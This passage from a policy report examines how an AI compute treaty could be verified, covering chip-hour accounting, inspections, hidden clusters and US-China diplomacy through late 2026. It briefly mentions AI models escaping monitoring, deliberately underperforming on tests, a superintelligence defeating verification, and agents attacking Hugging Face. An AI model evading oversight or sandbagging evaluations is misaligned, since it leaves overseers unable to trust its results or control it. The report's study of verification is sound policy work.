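A cluster of sixteen chips, the largest that the draft would leave unmonitored, would need about five years. MIRI's own figures are shorter, at 12 days and two years, because it assumes less precise arithmetic, which the same chips do faster. A treaty would therefore have to specify how to count operations, or two honest governments could disagree about the size of the same run.

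A company could keep a record of a declared run's data, code and settings, with copies of the model saved at regular intervals. Inspectors would repeat randomly chosen segments and check whether they got the same results. If 5% of the segments were false, repeating 60 segments would have about a 95% chance of exposing the fraud. This takes much less computation than repeating the whole run. The hard part is building a data centre that both governments trust not to leak the company's secrets.

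Such a check does not cover runs that a company did not declare. To rule those out, inspectors need to account for enough of the company's chip time that too little remains for a forbidden run. A run of 10²⁴ operations uses about 694,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so its owner would have to account for just over 90% of them. With 100,000 chips, the share rises to just over 99%.

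*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how companies could keep such accounts to prove they were slowing down. A company would log every task its chips performed, sort the tasks by whether they helped improve capabilities, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the figures. In one example, the share of computing spent on improving capabilities falls from 66% to 20%. Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version would be too easy to manipulate, but argue that extra measures could keep the error to about 6% even if a company had strong reasons to cheat.

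An error of 6% would be small enough to confirm a large slowdown, but too large to enforce MIRI's ceiling against a big company. If a company has 100,000 chips, 6% of a month's computing is enough for six forbidden training runs. A company with 10,000 chips couldn't complete even one run with 6% of a month's computing, but could with 6% of two months'.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company divides its computing power, and Anthropic wants embedded evaluators to verify this breakdown. This is useful practice for a treaty, although treaty inspectors, unlike METR, would need the right to insist on a check that the company wanted to drop. Tadepalli attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to research computing and favours regulation that limits such computing. Under that regulation, verifying how a company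 divides its computing power would matter more than verifying the size of any single training run.

### Whether banned research continues

Research on new training methods needs little equipment, so inspectors would have to rely mainly on interviews and whistleblowers, as MIRI's draft does. They could hold the interviews in neutral countries. They could also keep track of the hundreds to thousands of experts who might contribute to a secret project, and ask questions if several suddenly left their jobs. All these methods are possible now and have precedents.

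The chance that someone exposes a secret project depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each member has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 1,000 members has a 63% chance of being exposed that year, and one with 50 members has a 5% chance. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will need to know, so interviews, whistleblowers and espionage will become less reliable.

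*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore also considers monitoring chips. Someone who had secretly found a better method might want to use it on a large, monitored cluster, because large training runs need a lot of computing power. Inspectors could look for unfamiliar methods there. They could also run automatic classifiers on all requests to AI models, and on everything the models wrote or did in response, to catch attempts at forbidden research.

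That second measure would be extremely intrusive and would probably produce too many false alarms. If people sent five billion requests a day and a classifier wrongly flagged only one in 10,000, officials would face 500,000 false alarms every day. Screening a few thousand known experts would be more manageable, but it would miss an unknown student.

### How quickly a fixed ceiling loosens

MIRI's drafters cite a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms, and Scher and Thiergart use the same figure, but it may be too low. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates about sixfold. At that rate, a ceiling fixed at 10²⁴ operations would allow 216 times (6 × 6 × 6) as much effective compute after three years. To hold capability constant, governments would have to lower the ceiling to about 5 × 10²¹ by then.

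| Years after signing | Operations for the same capability | Time on 1,000 chips | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 29 days | 5 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²³ | 5 days | 10 months |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²² | 19 hours | 50 days |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 3 hours | 8 days |

The last column is the most worrying for inspectors. Lowering the ceiling on paper is easy, but after three years a group with 16 unmonitored chips could do in about a week what would have taken it five years at the start. Keeping that time at five years would require a limit on unmonitored clusters of less than one chip. At threefold improvement a year, 16 chips would need more than two months after three years, which gives inspectors a little more time but is still far less than five years.

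The calculation probably overstates the problem for small clusters. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. An invention might cut the compute needed for a huge run by three-quarters but hardly affect a run on 16 chips. The restrictions on research are also meant to slow the rate of improvement. If they held improvement to 1.5-fold a year, the effective ceiling would rise only 3.4-fold in three years. How long the treaty remains useful therefore depends largely on the research restrictions, which are its hardest rule to verify.

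### How little compute the Claude models needed

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he credits rapid progress in algorithms and considers training compute an insufficient guide to what a model can do. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

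The disclosure weakens the case for high ceilings. Of the four hard ceilings that Koopmanschap and Barten list, two are at 10²⁷ operations, proposed by Aguirre and by a team led by Miotti. MacAskill's joint project would set the same ceiling for its members. That ceiling would have allowed most of this year's Claude models with at least a tenfold margin. MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ would have stopped any that used more than a hundredth of Kaplan's figure. But if algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today could be trained within MIRI's ceiling in about two years and seven months.

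It also makes hidden clusters more dangerous. The smallest cluster that satellites can reliably find has about 10,000 chips. At the speed assumed above, a cluster of that size would need nine and a half months to perform 10²⁶ operations. A year of sixfold improvement would cut that to 48 days.

The LessWrong post calls this "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. It mentions Plan A, a proposal to publish advances in algorithms on the assumption that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. Vladimir Nesov, another forum member, replied that much depends on how many operations the more dangerous capabilities require. Kaplan was referring to "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest may have used considerably more.

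A secret project would need computing power for the final training run and, unless it could copy a good training method, for the experiments to find one. This is a reason to count research computing as well as training runs and, contrary to Plan A, to keep new methods secret.

Kaplan would rather judge finished models by their capabilities, their ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI contributes to developing its successors. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the model they tested was the one in use. They could compare digital fingerprints of the two models, calculated inside a protected part of the chip, but Scher and Thiergart expect it would take one to four years to make this method secure. They also warn that it may be impossible to prove that a very advanced model is not underperforming on purpose.

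Compute thresholds are still useful because officials can apply them before a model exists. They work better for deciding whom to inspect than for measuring danger.

### Lessons from nuclear and chemical inspection

Chips are in one respect easier to control than uranium, because only a few companies can make them, while uranium can be mined in many countries. Chips also need steady power, and a hidden stock loses value as newer chips come out.

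Arms-control treaties also show that rivals can accept very intrusive checks. From 1988 to 2009, American inspectors stationed outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, continuously monitored what left it. The Soviet Union, and later Russia, had the same right at a plant in Utah. Scher and Thiergart cite such an arrangement as precedent for their proposal to monitor data centre entrances jointly. They also recommend keeping AI data centres away from military bases, because a government that would admit foreign inspectors to a data centre might refuse to admit them to a base.

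Software is much harder to inspect than nuclear work. Nuclear work can leave traces of uranium that inspectors find by wiping surfaces, whereas a training run leaves nothing behind once someone deletes the records. Nuclear inspectors can also use the same threshold for decades, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays about the same. AI inspectors would have to keep lowering their threshold, because the computing power needed to reach a given capability has fallen sixfold a year.

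Chemical weapons are in some ways a closer comparison, because ordinary factories use many of the same substances. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whether a civilian plant must declare its activities and be open to inspection depends on which chemicals it handles and how many tonnes. The convention also lets a plant cover sensitive equipment during some inspections, as long as inspectors can still find out what they came to check. AI companies would need similar protection for their code.

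By July 2023, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all the chemical weapons declared by members of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stock, but investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. The inspections worked well for weapons that governments had declared, and AI verification is also strongest for what governments declare.

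The convention also lets any member demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, but no member did so in its first 25 years. An inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the government that requested it, and the accused government may retaliate with a request of its own. MIRI's draft relies on similar inspections, which governments might not request either. Routine visits to randomly chosen sites would not require one government to accuse another.

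### Hidden chips and other objections

Koopmanschap and Barten make the strongest technical case for doubting that an agreement could be verified. They think outsiders cannot rule out that a government is hiding a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The other parts of verification would work much better, but only on chips inspectors already know about.

Supporters can reply that the hidden stock would be hard to replenish. If every new chip went to a monitored site, inspectors would have to find the old ones only once. A government hiding a site would also have to keep builders, electricians and engineers quiet for years. Several weak detection methods can be effective together. Four independent methods, each with a 30% chance of finding a site, would have a 76% chance of finding it when combined. In practice the methods would not be fully independent, because a government careful enough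 to defeat one would probably prepare for the others.

How much hidden development an agreement can tolerate depends on its purpose. A pacing agreement could still work despite a small hidden project that stayed well behind the leaders, but a prohibition could not if that project might eventually produce a superintelligence. Even then, verification would help if it slowed the project enough to give others time to find it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that verification should make a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times longer, so that a one-month run would take over eight years. That delay is useful only if algorithms do not improve much in the meantime.

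Another objection is that the necessary inspections would reveal too much. This is hard to answer with existing technology, because most of the less intrusive methods are unfinished. A government that refuses to admit inspectors today might accept a sealed monitoring device in three years. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal, commercial and political obstacles, which they say might stop an agreement before the technical limits do. They also do not examine how the US and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

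If superintelligence followed AGI within six months, governments that had not already developed verification devices would have to choose between admitting foreign inspectors to their most sensitive sites and going without verification. Developing the devices now would give them a third option without committing anyone to a treaty. Governments would also have to develop them before superintelligence exists, because Scher and Thiergart doubt that any of these methods would withstand a superintelligence that was trying to defeat them.

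## Whether the leading states would agree: the record to December 2026

An international agreement on AI would depend mainly on the United States and China, because most companies near the frontier are American or Chinese. Neither government has promised the other any limit on how capable its AI may become. Since 2023, each has signed some international statements about AI but not others, which gives a rough idea of what they might accept.

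| Date | Document | Signatories at launch | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No |
| February 2025 | Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | 61 countries | No | Yes |
| July 2026 | Agreement on a World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries | No | Yes |
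| September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 20 countries and the European Commission | No | No |
| November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | 6 countries | No | No |

The July 2026 agreement is a treaty, and the other five documents are voluntary.

China joined the first declaration, on the risks of frontier AI, at Bletchley Park in England. The next day, Out-Law News reports, ten countries and the EU, but not China, arranged for government agencies to test new models before and after release. Six months later, China was also missing from the UK government's list of countries that signed in Seoul, where ministers warned that AI could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons. The positions reversed in February 2025, when China signed the Paris statement and the US and Britain refused, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*.

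The US signed both declarations made under President Biden and none of the documents issued since Trump returned to office. Its reluctance may therefore end with his presidency in January 2029, but several of the forecasts for AGI fall before then.

### The Call for Control

The Call for Control came from Finland and Norway on 21 September 2026. The Future of Life Institute put the number of supporting countries at 22, while Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21. The list in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Other leaders can still add their names.

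The leaders want companies to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to expertise. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

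The last request resembles an idea that some people on both sides of the timing debate favour, which is to have rules that take effect when AI reaches a measured capability. If the institution had set a threshold at AI that can run a research project without human help, governments would have to meet when a company's model passed it, and they would already know where, with whom and on what evidence. That could save months, but the institution could only call the meeting. The leaders named no threshold or deadline, and asked UN members only to "explore" the idea.

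The Call does not bind even its signatories. The testing it calls for would be mandatory only where a legislature required it. It does not mention superintelligence, although a high enough capability threshold would cover systems approaching it.

None of the signatories has jurisdiction over a leading AI company, but the chip industry depends on two of them, the Netherlands and Germany, which could make exports conditional on safety rules. The Call does not propose this, and either country would face strong American pressure if it tried.

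Stanciuc lists the US, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as absent. Absence did not always mean opposition, since the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the US and China. The G20 would at least bring the right governments together, but it works by consensus, so either the US or China could block a text. In November Britain and Norway announced that they would cooperate on AI security and international governance, among other subjects (Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

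### New York, Paris and Bridgetown

On 23 September, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the UN Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models, and better disclosure of incidents, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). These requests would apply to the models companies are building now. The briefing imposed no duties, and the US or China could veto any resolution that followed.

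Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the week's speeches but wanted each country to act immediately. He called for licences, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause serious harm, a halt to recursive self-improvement, and the exclusion of unsafe companies from national markets. Countries without frontier developers could exclude these companies without American or Chinese consent, though most would hesitate to be the only one giving up the best AI models.

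The Paris Call of 9 November included companies as signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI, and four civil society groups. Only five of the 20 countries behind the September Call signed in Paris, although the Paris list is also still open.

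The signatories of the Paris Call promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and to create a shared public collection of them. They also promised to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation. The risks they want to reduce include loss of control, which is part of what people fear from superintelligence. The Call relies on tests of frontier models to address this risk and sets no limit on building more capable systems.

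A safety group complained that the Paris Call is too weak, according to a November report in The Next Web. The text supports the complaint, since it provides for outside testing only "where appropriate" and sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The promise to meet official standards adds little in countries that have none. The promise to publish results is more useful, because outsiders can see whether a company has kept it. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Only two of the six companies in the White House accord, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the Call.

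Two weeks later, the summit in Bridgetown, where Guterres asked for a global framework within a year, ended with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Xinhua describes the document, despite its name, mainly as an appeal to governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Mia Mottley said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The Call to Action, too, is non-binding and sets no separate rules for superintelligence.

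### What the US and China have agreed with each other

The two governments have made more progress in direct talks. During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should discuss AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In September, shortly before Xi's state visit to the US, teams from both countries discussed AI during trade consultations (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Xi's visit led to a regular dialogue and a hotline for AI incidents.

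The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced the results on 25 September, and China's State Council followed the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They agree on the substance, which is a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another round in or by November, and a channel for incidents. The American text calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The State Council's English text calls it an "AI Dialogue", although the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the American term, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

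Neither government has said who would staff the hotline, how serious an incident must be to trigger an alert, or what should happen after one (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). These details matter because a government can't warn about an incident it doesn't know about. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had hit a Chinese bank instead, the United States could not have used the hotline to warn China until OpenAI recognised the agents as its own, though China could have used it to ask about the attack.

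US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the governments to exchange good practices for testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After agreeing to the hotline in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to the same report. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the talks include no commitment to slow AI development.

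Trump and Xi went a little further when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This extends the 2024 agreement between Xi and Biden on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but it is vague. In the same interview Bessent spoke of "major" military operations, and a general could approve a major operation and leave every strike in it to a machine. Neither country can easily check the software in the other's weapons.

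The dispute over chips continued throughout, and three days before the meeting the US moved to restrict China's use of foreign data centres. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He also said China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it could still buy under licence because it was trying to build its own, and that its chips were probably many years behind. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes friendly gestures between the two leaders while the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

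### What they say about superintelligence

Little of this is clearly about superintelligence. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump said he and Xi had discussed it in Shenzhen with great interest, but without defining it. Since the US government now calls all AI "Super Intelligence", they may have been talking about AI such as chatbots. The report's "minimum guardrails" are also doubtful evidence of a new agreement, because Bessent mentions no limit on AI development in his account.

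The two leaders differ in tone. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump, in Shenzhen, repeated his opposition to global regulation, while Xi called for the two countries to address security risks together and keep AI under human control. Xi's position is closer to what a treaty would need. But limits on frontier AI would hold back the leading country most, so a country that is behind has a reason to support them even if it does not fear losing control of AI. China's willingness to admit foreign inspectors to its own data centres would be a better test of Xi's intentions than his statements.

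Some experts in the United States and China expect only narrow agreements. The newsletter aisafetychina quotes a Tsinghua University scholar who calls a sweeping framework between the two countries "unrealistic". She recommends starting with risks that both clearly share, through steps such as technical exchanges on safety tests, scenario exercises, and a way to communicate about incidents. One reason she gives is that a government might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, a former Biden official who worked on AI policy toward China argues for a harsher approach that combines targeted talks with maximum pressure. The Trump administration is taking a similar approach, which may get it a hotline, but pressure on chips gives China little reason to reveal how many chips it has.

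### China's organisation in Shanghai

China has also set up an international body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan among the founders. Guterres attended the ceremony. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) describes the agreement as a treaty, so the organisation is no longer just a Chinese proposal.

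Xinhua describes the organisation's purpose as promoting cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", and mentions no inspections, limits on training or rules for superintelligence. The organisation could still matter later, because its members will have a secretariat and a regular place to meet, where they could start work on a safety protocol if China wanted one. The US would probably not accept rules from a body based in Shanghai, and China would distrust a project in which the US held 52% of the votes. Kazakhstan signed both the organisation's treaty and the Call for Control, which shows that a country can sign both.

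### Why two willing governments might still race

Two governments can both prefer an agreement and still fail to keep one. Suppose the US and China can each hold back or race. A country that races alone gains 50 from its lead, and the other loses 50. If both race, neither gains a lead. Each country that races also adds a 2% chance of a loss of control in which both countries would lose 1,000, which lowers each country's result by 20 on average. The numbers are invented, and the first number in each cell is the American result.

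| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 0, 0 | −70, 30 |
| US races | 30, −70 | −40, −40 |

If China holds back, the US gains 30 by racing and nothing by holding back. If China races, the US loses 40 by racing and 70 by holding back. Racing is better for the US either way, and China faces the same choice. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and lose 40, although neither would have lost anything if both had held back.

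The next table changes one assumption at a time. In each pair of numbers, the first is what the US would get by racing and the second is what it would get by holding back.

| Change | If China holds back | If China races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 or 0 | −40 or −70 | Both race |
| Inspectors have an 80% chance of exposing a racer early, and the other country then races too | −26 or 0 | −40 or −46 | Both hold back if each expects the other to |
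| Both governments put the risk from each racer at 6% | −10 or 0 | −120 or −110 | Both hold back |
| The US is certain that it would win a race | 30 or 0 | 10 or −70 | The US races |

Cheating no longer benefits a government here once inspectors have more than about a 43% chance of exposing it early, so they would not need to find every hidden chip. But verification doesn't guarantee an agreement, because a government that expects its rival to race will still race. The two governments have to build some trust before inspections can do much good.

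Fear of losing control works better. If each country that races creates more than a 5% risk of losing control, holding back is the better choice whatever the other country does, so neither has to trust the other. But both governments have to share the fear. If one believes the risk is 6% and the other believes it is 2%, the first holds back and the second races. Evidence that convinces both, such as joint tests of the same dangerous model, might therefore help an agreement more than another declaration would.

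A government's belief that it is ahead has the opposite effect. If it is sure of winning, it prefers an open race to mutual restraint, so even perfect inspections would not change its mind. The less it fears AI, the smaller the lead it needs to prefer a race. If it thought each racer posed a 2% risk, it would prefer to race only if it put its chance of winning above 90%. At a 1% risk, a chance above 70% would be enough.

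American officials talk as if the last row described their situation. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), and Bessent treats the American lead as protection. Both beliefs could change quickly, for example if a Chinese company released the world's best model or an AI system caused a disaster that nobody could blame on its user.

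### Voters and the pressure to slow down

The American public is more worried about AI than its president. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In November, Our World in Data, which cites the Quinnipiac figure, compared five surveys and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in all of them.

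Some campaigners are trying to turn this unease into support for a treaty. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* asks people to sign a call for "a global slowdown through international agreements", and the Center for AI Safety plans to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The campaign's leaders are online video creators who say they have more than 300 million subscribers in total, but many of those subscribers probably follow several of the channels, and subscribing to a channel doesn't mean supporting the campaign.

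The polls are good evidence that a president could slow AI down without angering most voters, but weaker evidence that voters would reward a deal with China. People can think AI is moving too fast and still want the US to stay ahead, and those who say they are "somewhat concerned" may not vote on the issue. Agreement between Republicans and Democrats would matter most for ratification, because the Senate can approve a treaty only by a two-thirds majority. A president could make a less formal agreement without the Senate, but the next president could drop it just as easily.

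In the example, political pressure would make the US hold back if its government would lose more than 30 in support by racing. But if Chinese leaders felt no such pressure, China would race, the US would lose 70, and American voters might well turn against restraint. Chinese leaders do not face competitive national elections, so they would need some other reason to hold back. The most plausible one is that an AI system nobody could control would also be outside the Communist Party's control.
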